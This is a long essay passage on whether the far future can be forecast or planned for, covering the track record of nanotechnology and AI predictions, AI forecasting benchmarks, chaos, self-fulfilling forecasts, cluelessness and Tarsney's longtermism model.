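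Forecasts of molecular nanotechnology have failed mainly on timing. According to MIT Technology Review, Drexler predicted that self-copying assemblers would arrive within a few decades. Forty years after his first book, nobody has built an assembler. In a 1993 statement held in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to devices of molecular size around 2015, and that with these "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". A good smartphone in 2015 roughly matched only one of the fastest supercomputers of 1993. Chip makers kept shrinking their devices, but by improving the old method of printing patterns with light.

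Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, was more cautious about dates. Pescovitz asked him in 1997, for *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, how long the technology would take, and he said there was no sensible way to tell. He also doubted that a universal assembler could work. Its fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat for the job, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Cowie and colleagues' success in placing carbon atoms weakens this objection slightly but does not show that Drexler's factories are practical. We can't yet test forecasts of how such factories would change society, because none exist.

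Some forecasts about nanotechnology seem to have done better, but only because "nanotechnology" also covers mainstream work on very small structures, as Keiper noted in *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003). In 2001 the US National Science Foundation expected the world market for nanotechnology to exceed $1 trillion a year within 10 to 15 years. Whether the market grew that large depends mostly on whether we count the full price of a product that contains one very small part.

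AI forecasts have missed in both directions. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions about computing and society. Karnofsky reports that about half of those for 2009 came true or nearly did, but that failures outnumbered successes by almost three to one among those for 2019.

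More recent forecasters have expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The median specialist expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

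In late 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some problems from FrontierMath, a test written by professional mathematicians, and expected them to remain too hard for AI for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch AI, which runs the test, added a harder tier, and the best system at the time solved about 5% of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

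Forecasts about AI's effect on work have often erred the other way. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they could. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025.

Nobody can yet score the broadest forecasts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. In the Olympiad forecast, specialists expected to wait eight years but waited only three. Shortening the experts' wait in the same proportion would move 2050 to 2035, but a single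 question is far too little evidence to justify that adjustment.

Disagreements that matter more for the far future have been harder to settle. The tournament's participants also estimated long-run threats to humanity, and specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, above all about AI (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). The organisers paid people to share their best arguments for four months, but neither side changed the other's view much.

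### From human history to superintelligence

We can score forecasts only over horizons of about fifty or sixty years, but the year 3000 is nearly a thousand years away. A more serious limit is that all our results come from a world run by people.

The record is a fairly direct test of how well we could forecast a world with advanced nanotechnology, because people would still be in charge there. It supports the claim that engineers can work out some future capabilities from known physics. But foreseeing that world also requires using ordinary social science to predict how people would respond, and Malthus, Jevons and Strauss got those responses wrong. They knew as much about human nature as we do, and their forecasts covered much less than a thousand years. Knowing that people will be in charge therefore seems to help forecasters less than those who think a nanotechnology world would be predictable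 suppose.

We can learn much less from this record about superintelligence. Many of the failed forecasts depended on choices that millions of people had not yet made, such as how many children to have or whether to accept a reactor nearby. Such choices would matter less if one capable agent with a stable goal controlled the outcome, so these failures are weak evidence against predicting the outcome from its goal. The successes are no stronger as evidence that such predictions would work. Tetlock's specialists seem to have done well by asking which governments had weapons programmes, felt threatened, and would not give way to treaties or sanctions, and nobody has a comparable record of working out what a superintelligence wants.

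Overconfidence may carry over better, because it is a fault in forecasters and does not depend on who runs the world. AI systems might be less overconfident, but for now humans judge what an AI's goal is. In the wilderness example, a forecaster had to be about 93% sure of the goal before she could predict the AI's world better than the human one. Kahn and Wiener seem to have been about that sure of their 100 innovations, and fewer than half arrived on time. If she were as overconfident as they were, the two goals would actually be about equally likely, and the human world would be much easier to predict.

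## Whether AI will make better forecasts of its own consequences

People made the forecasts in that record, but AI could take over the job. This is an important difference between AI and molecular nanotechnology. An AI might predict what its owners' rivals will do next, which a factory that places atoms precisely would not do, even if it built its owners faster computers. If AI learned to forecast far better than people do, it could make the world stranger but also help us predict what was coming.

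### How well AI forecasts in 2026

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that gives AI systems 1,000 new questions every two weeks. Nobody knows the answers yet, so the systems can't have memorised them. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and are often about one-off events such as elections. Others, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a certain date, come from databases. In 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every AI system, and the best systems did only about as well as the median member of the public.

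By July 2026, AI had almost caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. In the earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute had extrapolated that AI would draw level in November 2026.

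Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports forecasting scores on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9. The typical superforecaster and the best AI are therefore still closer to guessing than to perfect foresight.

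The AI systems and the superforecasters also did not answer the same questions. The superforecasters answered theirs in 2024, and the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but this adjustment becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had little time and did not work in teams, and that some AI systems copy the market. When GPT-4.5 could see market forecasts, its own forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable.

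The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by giving its best human forecasters and the ten best bots the same questions. The human team won by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. It won by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means giving what happened a probability about 22% higher, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% higher. Individually, though, nine of the ten humans beat every bot in spring 2026, and four did in summer.

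Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts a few months ahead at most. The spring Metaculus questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, all had answers by May. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but its first questions date from 2024, so nobody can score even its three-year forecasts until 2027. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) covered much shorter periods and found that AI systems and prediction markets were both generally less accurate the further they were from the event, though some AI systems beat the markets at the longer horizons.

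Researchers might avoid the wait by using models trained only on old texts. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) mentions a family of models whose training data stop at dates between 1913 and 1946. Someone could ask the 1913 model about 1963 and score the answers today. But these models are tiny by current standards, so a poor result would be weak evidence about how well the best AI can forecast. The people choosing the questions would also know how the century turned out, which could bias their choices.

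It is unclear whether AI's success on ordinary forecasting questions will carry over to questions about its own consequences. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, thinks in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's main advantage is that it can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on past cases and detailed analysis. This advantage is smaller when there are few past cases, and there are none of superintelligence.

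Planners also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if some other event occurs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Countries that sign a treaty may be less likely to fight each other only because they were already friendly, but the planner wants to know whether signing would prevent a war. To test whether AI can tell correlation from causation, the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

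The most important weakness of AI forecasters here is that, like human forecasters, they tend to underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts as a failure. AI now forecasts about as well as the best people on many subjects, but its own progress seems to be an exception.

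### How small errors limit any forecaster

AI forecasters will probably improve, but greater intelligence would not remove some limits on forecasting. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates one with a simple rule: square a number, subtract 1.9, and repeat. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and the numbers never settle into a pattern. Anyone who knows the starting number exactly can calculate all the others. But if the starting number is wrong by one part in ten billion, the predictions fail after 49 steps. Making the error a million times smaller delays the failure only to 74 steps.

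Mathematicians call such a system chaotic. A small initial error ε grows, on average, to about ε × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how quickly errors grow. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size D, it lasts for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(D/ε)

Making ε ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ to T, so each tenfold gain in precision adds the same amount of time.

Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for about ten days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) cites an estimate that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would extend this to about 15 days outside the tropics. If each tenfold reduction adds five days, the error growth rate λ is ln(10)/5, or about 0.46 a day, and errors double every day and a half. At that rate, measurements a million times more precise would allow forecasts 40 days ahead. Predicting whether it will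 rain in London on New Year's Day in the year 3000, about 355,000 days away, would take about 71,000 tenfold reductions. For comparison, the observable universe is about 37 factors of ten wider than an atom.

The real atmosphere is more complicated. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) describes a later stage in which errors no longer grow exponentially. Errors in small features such as individual clouds also grow faster than errors in large ones, so each gain in precision may extend the forecast by less than the one before. Many meteorologists have concluded that no amount of precision would allow detailed forecasts much beyond two weeks.

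The 2025 study disputes this. Using an AI weather model, the researchers found starting conditions from which forecasts stayed accurate for more than 30 days. But they found these conditions by working backwards from weather that had already happened, and the improvement was smaller when they used the same conditions in a different model. Even if the study is right, extending the limit to 30 or 60 days would not help anyone forecast the year 3000.

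History can also magnify tiny causes, though we have no equation for it. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had each been conceived as a girl. Events would have taken another course, but nobody in 1850, not even a superintelligence, could have measured what determined which sperm reached which egg.

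Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that people may be nowhere near them. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days away, which would have been impossible if ordinary forecasters had already reached the limit. This is a good reason to expect AI to forecast better than people over months or years. But extending the range from 300 days to the year 3000 would mean tripling it six or seven more times. If errors in political forecasts grow exponentially with time, each tripling would also require a far greater gain in precision than the last.

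### Predicting averages and steering events

We can often predict averages when we can't predict details. In the year 3000, July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January. *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) explains that the error in a weather forecast stops growing once it is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen weather situations. After that, the historical averages for the time of year are a better guide. Similarly, if we know the first number in the simple rule only roughly, we can't predict the thousandth, but we know that it will lie between −2 and 2.

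AI could become very good at finding regularities in how systems behave over the long run. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) tests AI on chaotic systems. It gives one score for how long the forecasts follow a system's true path and another for how well they reproduce its long-run behaviour. A forecaster who wants to know what share of people will live in cities, or how often wars will happen, needs only the second skill.

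But the averages may be unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point out that in some chaotic systems the averages drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into any of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. If AI makes lock-in possible, history may be a system of the second kind. Even if we knew that half of all civilisations like ours become permanent tyrannies, we would not know whether ours would.

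An agent that can influence events also has less need to predict them. Commenters on Heninger and Johnson's article gave the example of a pinball player, who can't calculate where the ball will be in a minute but can keep it within reach of the flippers. Similarly, people build roofs and heating systems that protect them even when they can't predict the weather.

The simple rule, which squares a number and subtracts 1.9, shows how much steering can improve forecasts. The rule leaves the number −0.96629... unchanged, but an error of 0.001 nearly doubles at each step, so after about ten steps the number could be almost anywhere in its range. Suppose an agent can measure the number to within 0.001 before each step and nudge it back towards this target. The number then stays within 0.002 of the target, and no nudge needs to be larger than 0.003. Anyone who knows the target can predict the number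 a million steps from now to within 0.002, even though the agent only has to look one step ahead.

This is why chaos does not refute the argument that a superintelligence's goals might let us predict the long-run outcome. A capable agent does not need to foresee the next thousand years if it can correct deviations while they are small. But it has to keep correcting them, because it would lose control of the number if it stopped for ten steps. It also needs to be powerful enough to make the corrections, which is much harder when other agents are working against it.

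### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts about themselves, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 95% chance if they rush to withdraw their money. If they stay calm whenever a trusted AI puts the chance of failure below 50%, and rush whenever it gives a higher figure, then a forecast of 5% and a forecast of 95% would each be accurate if published. Greater forecasting skill doesn't help the AI choose between them, so whoever controls the AI in effect decides whether the bank is likely to survive.

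Other forecasts defeat themselves. Suppose a border town has an 80% chance of being attacked, but the government will send troops if the published forecast is above 50%, which cuts the chance to 10%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, because the chance falls to 10%, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the chance stays at 80%. If the government instead sent more troops the higher the forecast, so that the chance fell steadily from 80% at a forecast of 0% to 10% at a forecast of 100%, a forecast of about 47% would be right. An AI that kept its forecast secret could correctly forecast 80%, because the government wouldn't react to it.

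The difficulty grows when the people or machines being forecast can also forecast. Imagine that a commander can attack one of two ports and that the defenders can guard only one. If the commander attacks the northern port 80% of the time, an outside observer who knows this can expect a Brier score of 0.16. Then both sides acquire AI that detects habits. The defenders would always guard the northern port if the habit continued, so the commander's AI advises choosing a port at random, and the defenders' AI advises the same. The observer's expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%, so the attack is harder to foresee even though both sides forecast better than before.

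If the commander's choice were truly random, no amount of intelligence would help the observer predict it. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article suggests that agents could use random numbers to stop a more intelligent agent from controlling them. Financial markets already work somewhat like the example of the two ports, because traders act on any pattern they can find in prices, which tends to remove the pattern.

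Better forecasting could also prevent some conflicts. If two countries both know which would win a war, they may agree on terms without fighting, and their AIs may be able to show each other that the countries will keep the agreement. A government without rivals might use better forecasts to stay in power, as MacAskill argues. The effect of better forecasting therefore depends on whether agents gain by being unpredictable to one another, as in a surprise attack, or predictable, as in a treaty, and more accurate AI does not determine which situation they will be in.

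### Better forecasts for whom

Even if AI eventually makes the future much easier to foresee, people today may not be able to foresee it any better. Suppose a forecaster today gives a 50% chance that some form of democracy will prevail in the year 3000, and she expects an AI in 2060 to put the chance at either 90% or 10%. Her forecast should stay at 50% if she thinks the two answers are equally likely, and she should raise it now if she has reason to think 90% is the more likely answer. Popper made a similar point about future discoveries.

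The AI of 2060 would also know what had happened since 2026, an advantage that has nothing to do with skill. If the first superintelligence already existed, the AI could study its actual goals, while a forecaster in 2026 has to guess who will build it and what they will want. The prospect of better forecasts is therefore a reason to postpone some decisions, but it does little to show us what those forecasts will be.

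Many people could benefit from AI forecasts. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and de Neufville thinks AI could make forecasting available to everyone. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised forecasting systems.

Six months may still be a long time in a competition. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* notes that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading. A government that could foresee its opponents' decisions a week before they foresaw its own might gain a similar advantage. Harford is uneasy about accurate forecasts coming from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. He quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be sure where someone will be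 tomorrow is "to make them be there".

The owner of the best forecasting system could use it to steer events and keep its real forecasts secret, as in the border town example. The owner could then foresee the future more easily than everyone else. Outsiders could ask for the system's forecasts, but they would have trouble checking any about events centuries away. In cases like the bank example, the owner could also choose the forecast it wanted to come true.

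## Whether it makes sense to plan for a future that is hard to foresee

Planning for the year 3000 may seem pointless if neither people nor AI can foresee much about it. It would be pointless if Vinge's strong claim were true and people could know nothing about the world after superintelligence, because, as Bostrom noted, they would then have no reason to steer the transition.

Planning can still make sense under partial ignorance. It requires a predictable difference between acting and not acting, which we can sometimes have without a predictable future. Suppose a country is equally likely to be free or unfree in the year 3000, and a treaty signed today would raise the chance of freedom from 50% to 51%. With the treaty, the outcome would be almost as hard to forecast, since a forecaster's expected Brier score would improve only from 0.25 to 0.2499. But the treaty might still be well worth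 signing.

The difference a planner makes also has to matter. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* gives an example of a difference that is predictable and lasting but worthless. If you shine a laser pointer at the sky, light of a known colour will be crossing a distant region of space in a billion years. A planner could fail to make a difference that matters because the effects of her act fade or because she can't tell whether they are good.

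### Whether effects wash out

The remote effects of an act probably don't shrink towards zero, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you stop to help an old woman across the road, you delay her, yourself and other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay means a different sperm reaches the egg. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of your stopping, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that remote effects do shrink towards zero, like ripples on a pond, and G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested something similar in 1903.

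These effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has a million independent effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the net effect is typically about a thousand units in one direction or the other. That could easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road.

However, a planner can only act on what she expects. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. These possibilities cancel out, so they give no reason to choose either way. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless. The act's actual effects may grow forever, but in expectation the far future is the same with or without it.

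Unpredictability alone does not make an action's effects wash out. Suppose a society's moral values drift at random, like a walker who tosses a coin before each step, and a reformer moves them one extra step for the better. Nobody can forecast where the values will be after 10,000 years, but on average they will still be one step better than they would have been without her. If instead some pressure pulls the values a tenth of the way back to a fixed point each year, only about 0.003% of her step will remain after a century.

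*The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) compares the world to a golf ball on a windy green. The ball rolls about unpredictably until it falls into a hole, where it stays. A nudge has a lasting effect if it changes which hole the ball falls into. One hole is human extinction, and another could be a world under the control of AI systems that can be copied indefinitely.

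MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that even human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. He thinks it more likely than not that another species on Earth would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If that failed, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point raises the chance of any civilisation existing here by only a quarter of a point. The other three-quarters of a point changes which civilisation exists here, so its value depends on whether humans would do better than their replacements.

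### Cluelessness

Even if an act has lasting effects, we may be unable to say whether they are good. Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate how many young children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, partly because parents may respond by having fewer children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be harmful and that it would be beneficial, and either effect could be larger than the benefit of the lives saved.

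Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume that they cancel out. Someone deciding whether to slow down AI research faces the same difficulty. A delay might give engineers time to learn how to set a machine's goals, or it might let a less careful country build superintelligence first.

One way to represent this is to let a donor hold many sets of probabilities at once, none of which the evidence rules out. They are like a committee of advisers, some of whom calculate that the bednets do good overall and some that they do harm. Greaves considers three rules. The first permits an act unless every adviser prefers the same alternative, so the donor may give or not give. The second permits an act only if no adviser prefers an alternative, so she may do neither. Under the third, there is no fact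 about whether she may give when the advisers disagree. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable.

Hilary Greaves is unsure how serious the problem of cluelessness is. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children raises the same problem, and most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

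Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On the prospects of longtermism* that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, so accidental effects are more likely to be bad than good. This would upset the balance between the mirror-image stories. But doing nothing also has accidental effects, so the argument counts against an act only if that act would have more of them than the alternative.

Cluelessness can make a plan much less valuable without making it worthless. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of changing the long-run outcome. If 75% of the possible changes are improvements, the project raises the chance of a good outcome by 0.5 percentage points. If only 51% are improvements, the increase is 0.02 percentage points.

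### Tarsney's model

Tarsney assumes that an act does some good on balance and asks whether the good lasts long enough to matter. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. His benchmark is spending it on public health in poor countries, which gives people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on preventing pandemics slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation will still exist in a thousand years, when he takes the far future to begin.

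After that, other events can cancel the effect. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humans had died out without the money, another species might have taken their place. In both cases the world ends up in the same state whether or not anyone spent the money. If catastrophes happen at a yearly rate a and replacements at a yearly rate b, the total rate of cancelling events is r = a + b. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt), the same formula as for the chance that an empire survives t years.

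The expected value of the money spent on pandemics is then

EV = p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(s(t − t_l))] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up the value of every year from t = 0, the start of the far future, to t_f, when life becomes impossible. The square brackets contain the value of civilisation in year t, first on Earth and then around other stars. The function n(x) gives the number of stars within x light years of Earth.

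| Symbol | Meaning | Tarsney's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation exists in 1,000 years | 2 × 10^−14 |
| v_e | Healthy years of life on Earth, per year | 6 billion |
| v_s | Healthy years of life around each settled star, per year | 300 million |
| s | Speed of settlement, as a fraction of the speed of light | 0.1 |
| t_l | Start of settlement, in years after the far future begins | 0 |
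| t_f | End of the period | 10^14 years, or 5 × 10^9 if people stay in the solar system |
| r | Yearly rate of cancelling events | Left open |

He chose most of these figures to be unfavourable to long-range planning. For p, he supposes that humanity would raise its chance of surviving by only one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year would put in 10^16 hours over that time. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, which makes p 2 × 10^−14. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* also cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by a full percentage point, which would make p at least 10^−7, five million times larger.

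If people never settle other stars, the value is the same every year, and the formula reduces to almost exactly

EV = p × v_e / r

With Tarsney's figures, this is 0.00012/r healthy years. It exceeds the benchmark of 10,000 only if r is below 0.000000012, or about one in 83 million a year. Thornley, in *Summary*, gives the same threshold and notes that an Earth-bound civilisation would probably face a higher risk.

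Space settlement raises the threshold for r considerably, to 0.000135, or about one in 7,400 a year. After t years, settlers moving at a tenth of the speed of light have filled a sphere t/10 light years in radius. Its volume grows with the cube of t, as does the number of stars in it while the settlers remain inside the Milky Way, where Tarsney assumes 0.000022 stars per cubic light year. The integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, so halving r makes the value from other stars 16 times larger.

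The fourth power also makes the threshold less sensitive to p. With settlement, making p ten thousand times larger raises the threshold only about tenfold, whereas the Earth-bound threshold rises in direct proportion to p. Thornley reports that if $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and the future solar system held a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the Earth-bound threshold would be 0.6% a year.

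### The model in three worlds

The model also applies to attempts to establish good political institutions. Tarsney expects r to be higher for these than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or introduce it themselves if we don't. We can therefore use the rates from earlier sections. In a world with nanotechnology and people in charge, suppose governments fall as often as the empires Ciliberti studied, and each new government is unrelated to the last. If AI produces lock-in, suppose only natural disasters can end the arrangement, at a rate of one in a million a year. If AI brings continued upheaval, suppose the political order has a 1% chance of being overturned each year.

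The table gives the far-future value of spending $1 million, as a multiple of the public health benchmark. It generously treats the difference between good and bad government as worth as much as the difference between having a civilisation and having none. The cautious columns use Tarsney's figures and the looser column uses Thornley's.

| World | r | Earth only, cautious | Earth only, looser | With settlement, cautious |
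|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in charge, with nanotechnology | 0.34% | 0.0000035 | 1.8 | 0.000006 |
| AI with lock-in | 0.0001% | 0.012 | 6,000 | 47 million |
| AI with continued upheaval | 1% | 0.0000012 | 0.6 | 0.0000012 |

The best and worst of the three worlds for long-range planning therefore both have AI. A planner who knows that superintelligence will arrive can infer little about whether her efforts will last unless she also knows how often later events will cancel them.

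Even the 1.8 for the human world is too favourable. In a critique of a draft of the paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that Tarsney assumes nothing can cancel an effect during the first thousand years. For a reform introduced today, cancelling events could happen from the start, so only about 3% of its effect would reach the far future in the human world, and about 0.005% in the world of continued upheaval. In the looser column, this reduces 1.8 to 0.06 and 0.6 to 0.00003, but hardly changes 6,000. The objection is weaker for survival, because humanity must survive the next hundred years to be alive in a thousand.

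Upheaval matters less if it ends in lock-in, when the outcome becomes fixed. If a reform lost 1% of its remaining effect each year, about 61% would be left after 50 years, and lock-in could then preserve it for a million years. After 500 years of upheaval, less than 1% would be left. So a planner needs to know how much upheaval will come between her act and lock-in. She also has to act before lock-in, because afterwards she would have almost no chance of changing the outcome.

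Tarsney concludes that a planner should look for cases where both the state she wants and its alternative would last. Suppose AI can make tyranny permanent but not freedom, and a free society has a 1% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. A reformer who keeps her society free today gains it only about a century of freedom on average. Tarsney also warns that the state that lasts might not be the one that matters. A huge civilisation might be almost certain to survive while how well it treats its members keeps rising and falling. A planner might then affect whether it exists without predictably making the future better.

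Under this model, if cheap weapons in the nanotechnology world kept the risk of extinction at 1% a year forever, preventing one catastrophe would gain humanity only about a century on average. Preventing it would be worth far more if the danger were temporary. The discussion of *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* describes one model in which risk falls, but only if safety research reduces it exponentially and fast enough. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends another model to allow for more complicated patterns of risk and for effects that persist for different lengths of time.

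### Tiny chances of vast value

Under Tarsney's cautious figures, public health is the better choice unless r is very low. But he also argues that we should average over our uncertainty, and then a few extreme possibilities can decide the result. In an example from Thornley, there is a one in a thousand chance that the settlement model is right. If it is, there is a one in a thousand chance that r is no higher than one in a million, and a one in a million chance that people surround stars with machines that support 10^25 lives at a time. With these probabilities, the expected value of the money spent on pandemics is over a hundred billion times the benchmark.

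If those chances are independent, the probability that all three possibilities hold is one in a trillion. Even then, the money makes a difference only with probability 2 × 10^−14. Many people doubt that anyone should act on probabilities this small. The reasoning that says you should would also have you give your wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward for it, however unlikely you think he is to pay.

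Defenders of this reasoning, such as the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, reply that rejecting it also has unwelcome consequences. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly smaller chance of a benefit if the benefit becomes vastly larger. But if each trade reduces the chance by 1%, about 3,000 trades turn a certainty into a chance of one in 12 trillion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to reject one of the trades, or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better.

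The two kinds of small probability in Thornley's example also seem to differ. The probability of 2 × 10^−14 is small because $1 million is a small share of what humanity could spend. If everyone contributed, the chance of making a difference would be 1%, so refusing to contribute because one's own share is tiny looks like refusing to vote. But the chance that stars will support 10^25 lives each stays the same however many people contribute, so it seems more reasonable to worry about an argument that depends on that chance.

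Tarsney proposes a test for how much a decision depends on very unlikely outcomes. The test is to ignore the best and worst possible outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and find how much probability must be ignored before a different option becomes the better one. In an early draft, he thought that ignoring a probability of about 10^−18 might be enough to favour the short-term option, but that with more optimistic assumptions it might take 10^−7 or more. In the final version, he calls cases like his example borderline by his own standard for when people may ignore small probabilities.

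Friedman and colleagues point out that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify preventing extinction. If seven billion people with an average of 40 years left to live all died, they would lose 280 billion years of life in total. (Friedman and colleagues give a total that is ten times too small.) That is 28 million times what $1 million saves at the public health benchmark, so spending $1 million on survival would do more good than spending it on public health if it reduced the near-term risk of extinction by more than about one in 28 million. The more optimistic estimate that Tarsney cites is a reduction of one in ten million, which would be enough. This argument does not support trying to influence which values or institutions prevail in the year 3000, since most of the benefit would go to people not yet born.

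### A rate that nobody can measure

The result depends mostly on r, the annual rate of cancelling events, and no record is long enough to measure it. If r is about 3/T, the chance of seeing no such event in T years is 5%. Five thousand years of recorded history without one would therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that r is below about 0.0006. Showing that r is below Tarsney's settlement threshold would take about 22,000 years without a cancelling event, and showing that it is below the Earth-bound threshold would take 250 million. Our species is more than 22,000 years old, but it had no nuclear weapons or AI for nearly all of that time.

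Tarsney says only that r is probably below 1% a year, and he sees no clear reason to rule out a value as low as 10^−20. One part of r is the rate at which alien civilisations might take our place. He cites research by Anders Sandberg, Drexler and Toby Ord, which found that plausible estimates of how often civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude.

An assumption that sounds modest can imply a strong claim about the yearly risk, r. Greaves and colleagues suppose that humanity has at least a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years, because they think it would be arrogant to be more than 99.9% sure that it won't. If r were constant and known, it would have to be about seven in a billion to give a 0.1% chance, which is below even the Earth-bound threshold. Their figure is easier to accept if it represents a small chance that r is extremely low.

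This is also Tarsney's reply to the problem of measuring r. A planner who doesn't know the rate should average the value of her plan over the possible rates, weighted by how likely each is. The low rates dominate that average, as they did for a forecaster who was unsure how long a state would last. But if she thinks low rates are very unlikely, this reply relies on a small chance of a very large value, and many people distrust that kind of reasoning.

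Whether planning for such a future makes sense depends on how seriously the planner takes lock-in. The forecaster in the earlier section gave a 20% chance that every step of the argument for lock-in works. In the looser Earth-only column, that chance alone makes the far-future value of the money about 1,200 times the benchmark, even without settling the stars. The figure still assumes that $1 million improves the odds by one in ten billion, which nobody has measured either. It also assumes that the planner is right about which outcome is better. If she is wrong, lock-in would preserve the mistake for just as long.

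## Which plans suit which kind of uncertainty

A planner who can't tell whether lock-in is coming still has to decide what to do this year. She could prepare to respond to whatever happens, work backwards from the world she wants, act before some opportunity disappears, put off choices she can't undo, or try to change which technology arrives first. Each strategy requires her to foresee something, often something different, and each goes wrong differently if she can't.

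### Adapting without predicting

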